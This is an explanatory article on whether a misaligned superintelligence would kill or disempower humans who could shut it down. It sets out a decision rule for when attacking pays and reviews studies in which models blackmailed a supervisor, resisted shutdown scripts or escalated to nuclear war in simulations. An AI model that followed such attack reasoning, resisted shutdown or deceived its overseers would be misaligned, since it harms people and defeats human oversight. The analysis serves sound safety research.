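# Humans as an obstacle to a misaligned superintelligence, and the role of conflict in existential risk

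## What does it mean to say that humans could be an obstacle to a superintelligence?

Humans would be an obstacle to a superintelligence if they could stop it, replace it or compete with it. One argument is that this could lead an artificial intelligence (AI) with even modest or mixed aims to destroy humanity or permanently take power from it. Many other arguments that AI could end humanity assume that the AI wants unlimited resources. The danger to humans as an obstacle would depend on questions familiar from the study of war: how badly each side could hurt the other, what an attacker would stand to lose, and whether the two sides could agree on terms they both prefer to fighting.

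### Basic terms

A *misaligned* AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. Developers train modern systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot simply inspect a finished system to learn its goals. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that people who do not understand an AI's inner reasoning are unlikely to learn before deployment whether it is pursuing the right intermediate goals.

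A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including strategy and technology. In one common account of how it might arise, an AI improves its own design, and each round of improvement makes the next one easier. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), this could take a system far past human intelligence in a fairly short time. Whether such a system would be misaligned is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043 at 50 percent or higher.

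In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines *takeover* as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of the civilisations that began on Earth, rather than acquiring it through deals with humans that the AIs largely keep. An AI that became dominant through contracts it honoured would not have taken over in this sense, no matter how little humans had left to decide.

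A takeover could leave humans alive. *Extinction* means that every human dies, while an *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a range of outcomes and analyzes extinction separately. If humanity survived but could never leave the solar system or develop advanced technology, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe without going extinct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, draws its main distinction between harms that humanity can probably survive and AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it. The obstacle argument needs the broader concept of existential catastrophe because an AI that wants humans out of its way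 may only need to remove their ability to interfere.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. They distinguish intentional from unintentional killing, and divide the intentional cases by whether states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself intend it. An AI that neither likes nor dislikes people could fit either category, since it might kill them deliberately to achieve some other goal, or without intending to.

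A superintelligence might want humans' resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares also recalls, from a figure he warns he has not checked for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight gives in a day. He argues that the sun's far greater energy would not protect us, because an AI can harvest both and has reason to take the smaller source as long as the gain is worth the effort. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth in pursuit of some end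 and wipes out humanity in the process.

People might also die as a side effect. An AI that enclosed the sun to collect its energy would freeze the Earth. Greenblatt mentions industry on a scale that would boil the oceans.

Then there is interference. A humanity that has just built one superintelligence can build another, Soares argues, and the second could be a problem for the first even if unaided humans could not. Greenblatt adds that killing large numbers of people might raise the odds that a takeover succeeds, or help the AI to hold on to power afterwards if its dominance is incomplete. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thinks this motive plausible for weak AIs and close to negligible for very powerful ones.)

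This section covers interference and how it affects the other two reasons. Interference needs separate treatment because how much an AI would give up by sparing people differs in each case. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive through an industrial expansion would probably delay an AI by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Even a faint preference for human survival could be enough for an AI to accept that. He thinks such a preference is unlikely to save many people if killing them helps an AI to win or keep power. Arguments that an AI would spare people despite wanting resources may therefore not apply when people threaten it.

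One of these reasons can also lead to another. Suppose an AI's factories begin to ruin the climate. The AI isn't hostile to anyone, but people now have cause to shut it down, so a population it could have ignored becomes a danger to it. Or suppose the AI disarms humanity purely for its own safety. Nobody can then stop it from taking land, water and sunlight if it later wants them.

"Obstacle" itself covers several relations, which call for different responses:

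- A **passive obstacle** is in the way and does nothing about it, like an old oak on the route of a new road. The builders can fell it or bend the road. People who happen to live where an AI wants to put solar panels are an obstacle of this kind.
- An **active threat** can strike at the other party, like a health inspector with the authority to close a restaurant. Humans are a threat to an AI in so far as they can shut it down, replace it, damage it or defeat it.
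- A **competitor** wants the same thing, like a second bakery that opens across the street. Humans compete with an AI when they use energy or materials that it wants, or when they could build a rival AI that would.

An AI can go around a passive obstacle, and it can sometimes neutralise a threat without violence by copying itself to machines that humans can't reach. Competition for resources is harder to escape this way, because a disarmed competitor still consumes them, and the two sides must divide them or fight over them. A threat also depends on what each side expects the other to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a *security dilemma*, in which one side alarms the other by taking steps to protect itself. In its account, humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI anticipates that humans may try to shut it down.

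### Fanatical and non-fanatical AI

In the best-known thought experiment about AI risk, a machine given the task of making paperclips takes over the world because that would lead to more paperclips. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, calls such systems *fanatical*, meaning that they maximise one fixed goal without limit and accept any risk or loss that raises the expected total. titotal's *The bullseye framework* rejects the assumption that advanced AI will be fanatical, because neither humans nor existing software are. A *non-fanatical* AI has limited, mixed or changeable goals and would not sacrifice everything else to maximise one thing.

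titotal illustrates the difference with a paint factory. Version 1.3 of an AI makes red paint. It learns that its owners will soon replace it with version 2.0, which will have different goals and make blue paint. If version 1.3 is fanatical, this routine upgrade is the end of everything it works for, and it has to rebel: it can escape and spread as a computer virus, sabotage its successor, or kill the people who had the idea of blue paint. It will probably fail. That does not deter it, because any chance of a universe full of red paint outweighs the certainty of none. A non-fanatical version 1.3 lets the upgrade go ahead, gains computing power and better methods, and starts on the blue paint.

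The placid system in this story is an extreme case. It does not mind what its future goals are, so it loses nothing by being replaced. Many agents fall between the two extremes. An AI might have a *satiable* goal, one that a limited amount of resources satisfies almost completely, and still care a great deal about keeping those resources. An AI can also have goals without being fanatical about them. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, so a superintelligence will very likely show it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* objects that "goal-directedness" is a vague term, and that the sort favoured by economic pressure may not be the sort that implies a zealous drive to control the universe. Both could be right, since an AI could plan competently years ahead in pursuit of a modest goal.

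A small target is not enough to make an AI non-fanatical, either. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, recall a version of the thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an AI is told to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them, but it can never be completely certain of its count, so it converts the solar system into equipment for checking it. Whether an AI is fanatical depends on how far it will go to remove the last bit of uncertainty. A fanatical AI would also not tolerate even the faintest threat from humans, while one that could accept a small risk might leave people alone.

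Commenters on *The bullseye framework* asked titotal whether limits of this sort make an agent safe. He had written that godlike power would not lead him to rip the Earth apart to serve a fixed goal. Another reader similarly said that a being with such power should hardly intervene at all, because humanity should make its own future. A commenter called Signer asked whether this reader would not use up a star to stop somebody else from meddling with that future. Even a wish to leave the world alone can call for drastic action against anyone able to spoil it. The reader answered that a non-fanatical agent holds back because it is uncertain about its own values. Signer replied that such uncertainty behaves like any other preference and does not guarantee restraint in general.

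Signer is right that drastic action does not require an unlimited goal, but that leaves open how often agents with limited goals would take it. A being that commands galaxies loses almost nothing by using up a star, whereas an AI that still runs on electricity from human power stations would risk its existence by attacking. titotal concedes part of the point in the same discussion. He imagines a "neutral sociopath", a person who places no value on other people, positive or negative, becoming superintelligent. He can see an argument that this person would attack humanity for self-preservation, but not why they would go on to kill the Sentinelese, an uncontacted people on a remote island. The obstacle argument therefore applies to people who can interfere with the superintelligence, and gives no reason to hunt down the rest.

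### The claim in numbered form

The argument rests on four premises.

1. **The AI has something to lose.** Something that it values depends on its survival, its freedom to act, its present goals or its resources.
2. **Humans can take it away.** They can shut the AI down, retrain or replace it, attack it, or build a rival.
3. **Removing humans is feasible.** The AI can kill or disempower them at a cost and risk smaller than the loss it would otherwise face.
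4. **No cheaper protection or bargain is available.** The AI cannot make itself safe by hiding, by defending itself or by reaching an agreement that it trusts.

If all four conditions hold, even a non-fanatical AI has sufficient reason to remove humanity as an obstacle. Any concern the AI has for people is part of the feasibility condition, because an AI that cares about human lives counts their loss as a reason against removing humanity.

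*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* restates the standard view that an AI would probably have something to lose, because it would prioritize its own continued operation whatever its final goal. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. titotal accepts the idea only for fanatical systems, and also argues that training punishes violent strategies long before they could succeed. Seth Herd, a commenter on *The bullseye framework*, argues that instrumental convergence applies to any goal, even one the agent pursues lazily. The paint factory example shows why this disagreement matters. If a system is content with any successor, humans can't threaten anything it cares about, so the argument that they are an obstacle doesn't apply to it.

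The premises about human power and feasibility are in tension, because as an AI grows stronger, humans become both easier to remove and less dangerous to it. Another commenter in that discussion concluded that any AI able to destroy humanity would not find people even an inconvenience, and could keep them content with a tiny fraction of its energy. The obstacle argument therefore requires either a period in which the AI could defeat humans but might also lose to them, or a threat that does not fade as the AI grows stronger. The main candidate for a lasting threat is the rival superintelligence that Soares describes, since it could match the AI even after humans no longer could.

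An AI that could easily protect itself without killing people might still leave them with little. Soares considers whether an AI might watch humanity closely enough to catch every attempt to build a competitor, and judges that killing everyone would be much easier. If he is wrong and surveillance is easy, people would survive, but under permanent supervision by a system that decides what they may invent, which could itself amount to an existential catastrophe.

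A bargain could preserve more. Salib and Goldstein expect humans and AIs to compete for scarce resources as humans do, with incentives both to cooperate and to dominate by force. They propose strengthening the incentive to cooperate by giving capable AIs rights to hold property and make contracts. How well humans would fare depends on what they can offer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that people keep their bargaining power as long as they are indispensable to creating value. The paper also observes that the two sides need not negotiate explicitly, and that disagreement between them need not take the form of war. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* starts from a world in which humans can credibly punish a misaligned superintelligence, then progressively weakens their position. The AI first becomes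 too strong to punish but must compete with rivals for what humans produce, then has no rivals, and finally has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

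## Would an AI with limited aims gain from removing a threat?

An AI with limited aims would gain from removing a threat if fighting humans offered it more, on average, than living alongside them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave an early statement of instrumental convergence, arguing that even AIs with harmless goals will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract these tendencies. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that whether such an AI would turn aggressive depends mainly on what it expects from cooperation compared with an attack that might fail.

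### The decision rule

As a formula, the AI attacks if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *C* > *V*

where *p* is its chance of winning, *W* the value it places on its future after a victory, *L* the value of its future after a defeat, *C* the cost of attacking, and *V* the value of its future if it keeps the peace. The cost covers the resources it spends, damage to the machines it runs on, and any concern it has for the people it would harm. *L* is zero if humans delete a beaten AI, and higher if they keep it running in some form. Human retaliation would raise *C* or lower *L*. The AI has to rely on its own estimate of *p*, so an overconfident one would attack at worse odds than it realised.

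The rule covers only part of what a takeover attempt requires. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) hypothesised that capable planners have reason by default to gain and keep power. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he separates three prerequisites for a takeover attempt: the AI must be able to plan towards goals, its goals must be of a suitable kind, and its overall incentives must favour takeover. The rule describes the incentives and assumes that the AI can plan. It includes the AI's goals through the values that the AI assigns to victory, defeat and peace.

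Suppose an AI with modest aims can use at most 1 unit of resources per period, and humans already let it have that unit. Its discount factor β is 0.99, so it values a unit next period at 99 percent of a unit now. If nobody could ever shut it down, its future would be worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100.

Now let *h* be the chance per period that humans shut it down for good. The AI receives next period's unit only if it survives, so that unit is worth β(1 − *h*) today. The unit after that is worth the square of this amount, and the whole series adds up to

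*V* = 1 / (1 − β(1 − *h*))

With *h* at 1 percent, *V* is about 50. The threat of shutdown has halved the value of the AI's future, even though humans have taken nothing from it yet. If attacking uses up no resources and defeat leaves the AI with nothing, it attacks once its chance of winning exceeds about 0.50. The table shows the chance it needs at other levels of threat, and the chance needed by a more ambitious AI that receives the same unit in peace but could use ten times as much after a victory.

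| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of peace | Odds needed if winning is worth 100 | Odds needed if winning is worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 91% | 9% |
| 0 | 100 | never attacks | 10% |

An AI with limited aims would not fight humans for resources, but it might still fight them for safety. When *h* is 1 percent, certain victory would improve the modest AI's position by 50, all of it from removing the risk of shutdown. The ambitious AI would gain 950, of which 900 is extra resources. If humans became harmless, the modest AI would have no reason to fight, while the ambitious one would still fight once its chance of winning reached 10 percent instead of 5. Reassurance can therefore work on an AI with limited aims, but it does very little to deter one that wants the universe.

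The modest AI is this easy to reassure only because it already has what it wants. If humans allowed it half a unit per period, peace would be worth 25 at a 1 percent risk of shutdown, and the AI would attack if its chance of winning were above 25 percent. With no risk of shutdown, it would still attack if that chance were above 50 percent. Shulman suggested building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between an AI's payoffs from cooperation and from successful aggression. In the example, supplying the full unit closes the part of the gap that comes from the extra resources the AI could gain by attacking, but humans have to lower *h* to close the rest.

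A cost of 10 raises the odds of winning that the modest AI needs before it attacks at *h* = 1 percent from 50 to 60 percent. Leniency towards a beaten AI lowers them, to 38 percent if defeat still leaves it a future worth 20. An AI that is growing stronger also has reason to wait. At 60 percent odds, it does better to wait one period if its odds will rise by more than about 0.2 percentage points. A long peace with such an AI would therefore be weak evidence that it has no motive to attack.

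### The confrontation question

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies a version of this decision in which the AI cannot lose. In each period it either carries on under human control, with a chance *h* of shutdown, or confronts the humans. Confrontation always succeeds. It costs *C* once, and the AI forgoes its reward for that period, but from then on it receives the same reward as before and nobody can switch it off. With a reward of 1 per period, its net incentive to confront, written Δ, is

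Δ = β/(1 − β) − *C* − 1/(1 − β(1 − *h*))

With β at 0.99 and *h* at 1 percent, victory is worth 99 and peace about 50, so the AI will confront humans if the cost, *C*, is below 48.75 periods' worth of reward. A less patient AI, with β at 0.9 and a 10 percent risk of shutdown, will do so only if *C* is below 3.74. If β is 0.5, the AI keeps the peace even when *C* is zero and humans have a 50 percent chance of shutting it down each period. With no risk of shutdown, Δ is −*C* − 1, which is negative for every AI in the model. Takeover brings these AIs no additional resources, so the model isolates safety as a motive.

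Saklakov then lets the humans respond. They can trust the AI or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down, and the AI can cooperate or fight. His main theorem concerns *equilibria*, pairs of choices that neither side would change alone. If Δ is zero or positive, no stable peaceful equilibrium exists, because the AI loses nothing by attacking humans who trust it, and the humans know this and so pre-empt it. If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium.

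The abstract's condition for conflict is that the AI "loses nothing by attempting takeover". This refers to the AI's overall balance of gains and losses, so the absence of a direct loss from fighting is neither necessary nor sufficient. The patient AI above meets the condition even with a direct loss of 40, and the AI with β at 0.5 fails to meet it even with no direct loss.

This result depends mostly on three assumptions. One is that an attack is certain to succeed. If the patient AI had only an 80 percent chance of winning, the largest loss it would accept to attack would fall from about 49 to 29, and with a chance below about 51 percent it would not attack at all. The assumption also means that humans can defend themselves only by acting before the AI does.

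The theorem also keeps *h* fixed whatever the humans decide. Trusting the AI is supposed to mean letting it run without interference, yet the AI's payoff from peace still includes the full risk of shutdown. If trust reduced that risk to zero, Δ would be negative and mutual trust would be an equilibrium. The theorem therefore assumes that humans remain a threat even when they choose peace. That may well be realistic, since a later government could change its mind or an operator could make a mistake. But it depends on whether human promises can last, and the model doesn't let the two sides bargain over that.

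The remaining assumption is that each side knows the other's incentives. Saklakov argues that checking whether Δ is negative could be computationally intractable for a complex AI. Humans who cannot tell a peaceful AI from a dangerous one may act against both pre-emptively, and he accepts that this could start a conflict the AI never wanted. An AI with no motive to attack would still need some way to show that it has none.

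The paper's broadest claim, that nearly every misaligned AI has a positive incentive to confront humans, is less well supported than its thresholds. It rests on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that in many environments the best policy for most goals avoids shutdown. How widely such results apply is disputed, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* is devoted to their limits. Saklakov's own figures also include an exception. With β at 0.99, *h* at 1 percent and a cost of 50, a misaligned AI would rather not be shut down, but fighting to prevent it would leave it slightly worse off.

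### AIs that do not mind being shut down

The calculations so far treat shutdown as a total loss, but for an AI that cares about some result in the world, the loss depends on what happens to that result afterwards. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, lists avoiding shutdown among the steps likely to help with almost any aim. This is most convincing when nobody else would achieve the aim. An AI that wants a disease cured loses little by being shut down if its successor will cure the disease just as well.

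Let *S* be the value that the AI places on the future after its own shutdown. Peace is then worth (1 + β*hS*) / (1 − β(1 − *h*)). If a successor would do half as well by the AI's standards, *S* is 50, peace is worth about 75, and the modest AI needs a 75 percent chance of winning instead of 50 percent. If the successor would do equally well, peace is worth 100 and the AI has no motive to fight. titotal's placid paint-making AI is in this position.

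*S* can also be negative, because developers might retrain the AI so that its successor works against what it now values. By the AI's current standards, that is worse than deletion. With *S* at −50, the AI attacks at 25 percent odds. For the same reason, indifference to being switched off would not be enough to make an AI peaceful, since it could still resist a change to its goals.

### Impatient AIs

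An AI that discounts the future heavily has less to protect. If attacking causes the modest AI no loss and defeat leaves it with nothing, the required odds of winning simplify to 1 / (1 + β*h*/(1 − β)). These odds depend roughly on how the risk of shutdown, *h*, compares with the discount rate, 1 − β. When the two are equal, the AI attacks at about even odds. With a 1 percent risk of shutdown, it needs odds of 99 percent if β is 0.5, 92 percent if β is 0.9, and 9 percent if β is 0.999.

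Impatience offers some protection, but it would make AIs less useful for the long projects people want them to run. Saklakov observes that a short-sighted agent may be easier to manage but ineffective at long-term tasks. Impatience also doesn't prevent every kind of harm. An impatient AI would be bad at conquest but might steal recklessly. With β at 0.5, for example, its whole peaceful future is worth at most 2, so it would accept certain shutdown in exchange for an immediate gain of 3.

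### Risk-averse AIs

A risk-averse agent prefers a sure thing to a gamble with a somewhat higher average payoff. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends that developers train risk aversion into AIs as a defence in case they turn out misaligned. Its main example is an AI that values a wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). This function climbs quickly and then flattens, so the AI values a few hundred dollars nearly as much as the whole universe. It would choose a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe. An AI ten thousand times less risk-averse would make the same choice if the $394 were raised to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. A risk-neutral AI with even odds of takeover would want more than half the universe to stay peaceful.

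These deals work only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. *Risk-Averse AIs* concedes that they would fail with an AI almost certain to win, but suggests they could work with the weaker systems that come earlier. Developers could also make an AI too risk-averse. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with 99 percent certainty than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

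Another difficulty is that living under a threat of shutdown is a gamble. Humans might shut down the modest AI, with β at 0.99 and *h* at 1 percent, after two periods or after five hundred, so its discounted total under peace could fall almost anywhere between 1 and 100. If it is moderately risk-averse and values any total by its square root, peace is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 45, which is less than the average of 50.

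Risk aversion now makes the AI less willing to launch a risky attack but more willing to launch a safe one. An attack that yields either 100 or nothing is even riskier than peace, so the AI requires a 67 percent chance of winning, where a risk-neutral AI would require 50 percent. But if victory is certain, the AI will give up as much as 55 to escape the threat, where a risk-neutral AI would give up at most 50. Risk aversion is therefore least useful as a safeguard against the AIs most able to win.

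*Risk-Averse AIs* considers other motives for seizing power. An AI that cares about the number of paperclips in the wider world might do so to make that number more predictable, though the paper calculates that slightly higher pay would outweigh this motive. An AI might also attempt a takeover to prevent catastrophes. The paper replies that such an AI would care almost as much about making a catastrophe less severe as about preventing it, and would prefer a likely payment that lets it do this to a takeover. A risk-averse AI that values only human welfare is harder to buy off, since it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of something even worse. The paper advises developers not to combine risk aversion with such a goal. Its replies on paperclips and catastrophes are persuasive for an AI that expects to receive and spend its pay, but an AI that expects humans to shut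 it down first still faces the gamble described above.

Current models are far less risk-averse than the proposal requires. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, roughly the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up to avoid the risk. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was about 5 percent at the lowest stakes and about 15 percent at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5's premium rose from 10 to 24 percent, while two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. By comparison, even the AI that would settle for $3.94 million would give up about 86 percent of the average value of a coin flip for $10 million. The paper leaves open why caution rises with the stakes. The models may be reproducing a human pattern in their training data, or later training may have made them careful about high-stakes decisions.

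Training can probably make an AI more risk-averse. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports success in making Qwen and Gemma models of 9 to 31 billion parameters risk-averse in situations unlike those they trained on, but leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for offers of reward to secure the models' cooperation. *Risk-Averse AIs* also cites initial experiments in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. Researchers cannot safely test whether it would hold when an AI has a real chance to take over the world.

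### Would training remove the motive?

titotal challenges the argument at an earlier point, by asking whether training would produce an AI that attacks whenever attacking pays. His objection is that training punishes every violent strategy short of total victory. An AI that kills a hundred people gets itself deleted. One that kills ten thousand also brings down the company behind it, and long before the toll reaches a billion, governments have banned whole branches of the technology. Only an AI that kills everyone comes out ahead. Trial-and-error training improves a system in small steps, and every step between minor misdeeds and world conquest ends in deletion.

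titotal compares AI training to dog breeding, in which the animals that bite their masters leave no descendants. An AI that lets people switch it off gets more computing power and a successor, so training should favour systems that accept shutdown. He expects this effect to last even after an AI becomes strong enough to win, because a rule against killing more than a certain number of people seems to him much easier to learn than the same rule with an exception for killing everybody. He assumes that AI improves fairly slowly and that taking over the world is hard. He also accepts that some developers might reward violence, such as a dictator who trains an AI on ever larger wars.

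This kind of selection acts only on AIs that attempt to rebel, and an AI that follows the decision rule makes no attempt while its chances are poor. The modest AI in the example waits for better than even odds, so throughout its training it would behave just like a harmless system, and its developers would have no failed rebellion to correct. A fanatical AI willing to attack at odds of 1 percent would reveal itself. titotal's argument is therefore a good reason to expect fewer fanatical AIs, but a weaker reason to expect that a patient AI with limited aims would stay peaceful once it could win.

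Developers can also punish only the behavior they notice. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* describes an assistant that is told to find a great television at a great price and might deceive people or exploit security flaws to do it. The company would stop the tricks it detected, but the others would continue to earn rewards. Such training could make a system more patient and better at deception.

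titotal has a partial answer, which is that plotting is costly. An AI that spends its time simulating world conquest has less left for its job, and should lose out to one that concentrates on the work. This counts against an AI that is always scheming. It has less force against one that gives no thought to takeover until an opportunity appears, and then works out that attacking would pay.

His stronger argument concerns shutdown itself. Developers stop, retrain and replace their models all the time, and a system that resisted in small ways would often get caught. If this training leaves an AI content to be replaced, then *S* is high and the AI has little to gain from an attack, even when it is sure to win. But the AI might instead have learned to accept shutdown only when resistance is hopeless. The two kinds of AI would behave alike while resistance was hopeless, so developers could not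 tell from good behaviour during that time which kind they had built.

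## Do present AI systems act against people who stand in their way?

Some researchers have tested directly whether models act to protect themselves. They tell a model that someone is about to replace it or switch it off, give it a way to interfere, and record what it does. Several leading models have interfered, using blackmail in one experiment and bypassing a shutdown script in another. It is much less clear that they were protecting themselves, because small changes in the prompt's wording often make the behaviour disappear.

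### Blackmail in a simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models from various developers access to a fictional firm's email. Each model was assigned a goal and could infer from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately removed milder options. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a review of such experiments, several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the shutdown was cancelled. Most of the 16 resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar.

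*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports blackmail rates of 79 to 96 percent. That range probably describes only the models most prone to blackmail, since the review mentions attempts by only several of the 16 models. Models often disobeyed direct orders not to cause harm.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that the models in the study acted against the company when they faced replacement or when their goal conflicted with the company's. In the most extreme variant, which Anthropic itself called "highly improbable", the chief technology officer was stuck in a room that was losing oxygen and heat. The model often chose not to report the emergency, leaving the officer to die.

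*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* describes a follow-up study by Gomez that tested ten models with and without an externally governed channel for escalating the problem. The models resorted to blackmail in 38.73 percent of runs without the channel and 1.21 percent with it. This fits the fourth premise of the obstacle argument, that an AI attacks only if it has no easier way to protect itself. It also means that the original rates are weak evidence of what models do when they have reasonable alternatives.

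Gomez also found that two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, used sensitive information to pressure people even when nobody threatened the models and their goals did not conflict with anyone's. This result fits the argument less well. Including a compromising secret in a prompt may be enough to make a model use it, in which case some of the blackmail in the original study would have little to do with replacement.

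### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, used a simpler test. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, the researchers warned the model that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

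One explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. The researchers asked the model for a set of answers, then announced a shutdown that would prevent it from giving them, without saying which mattered more. When they added a request to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted its work. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

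Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt stated that shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when the team explained that they could comply by continuing to request the next problem.

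So ambiguity accounts for most of the behaviour of o3 and GPT-5, but less of Grok 4's. This is only partly reassuring, because a developer who has to anticipate each conflict between a task and an order to stop, and decide in advance which takes priority, will sometimes forget.

### Self-preservation or finishing the job?

Researchers can test why a model resists shutdown by changing what happens after the shutdown, which is the quantity *S* in the decision rule. If the model resists only to finish its task, it should stop resisting when a successor will finish the task. If it has a general goal of surviving, it would still resist.

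Experiments that told models what shutdown would mean for them had conflicting results. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Palisade found that models resisted more when told they would never run again, and called this survival behaviour. But Thorstad reports that models stopped resisting altogether when the DeepMind team told them it was going to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model with a strong wish to survive should have kept resisting.

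An interest in finishing the task could explain both results. A model that will never run again cannot return to the unfinished problems, but a more capable successor could solve them. If so, the models are more like titotal's paint-making AI, which does not mind an upgrade, than like creatures afraid of death. A cleaner test would be to tell a model that it will never run again and that another system will certainly finish the job. The DeepMind variant comes close to this, and its result fits an interest in the task better than a wish to survive. It doesn't rule out a weaker general wish to survive that a clear instruction can override.

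The blackmail study is harder to classify this way. Replacement threatened both the model and its assigned goal, and *I must delete the evidence* describes the models as defending the goal they had when they were deployed. The supervisor is no safer in either case. The argument about limited aims requires only that the AI have something to lose, and an ordinary assignment may be enough to give it that.

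Models may also realise that a scenario is a test and play the part it seems to call for. In the blackmail study, though, they blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning. The opposite would be more likely if they had only been playing a part. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not assign the belief at random, so something else about a run could have made the model more likely both to believe the scenario and to blackmail.

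Thorstad has four objections to using the shutdown results as evidence of existential risk: the task involved no serious harm, it was a single task in a single study, clearer instructions removed the resistance, and most of the resistance came from one of the 13 models, Grok 4. He suggests that the other 12 could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That depends on the prompt, because Grok 4 stands out only after the instructions mention compliance. Before that, the three most capable models all resisted nearly every time, which counts against the hope that the problem will fade as models improve.

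### Language models as national leaders

Simulated crises test how models behave when an opponent can hurt them. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action without first seeing the other's choice. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

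| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one to represent accidents, and these replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, although it had already chosen extreme steps. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

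In all 21 games, no model made any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of all actions. Models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against another model. In games with a time limit, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent of its matches. In one of these games it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the final turn. Just before the attack, Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on threats. Gemini's mistake illustrates the previous section's argument that a long peace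 is weak evidence about a patient AI. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the effect of time pressure cannot be fully separated from the scenario's other details.

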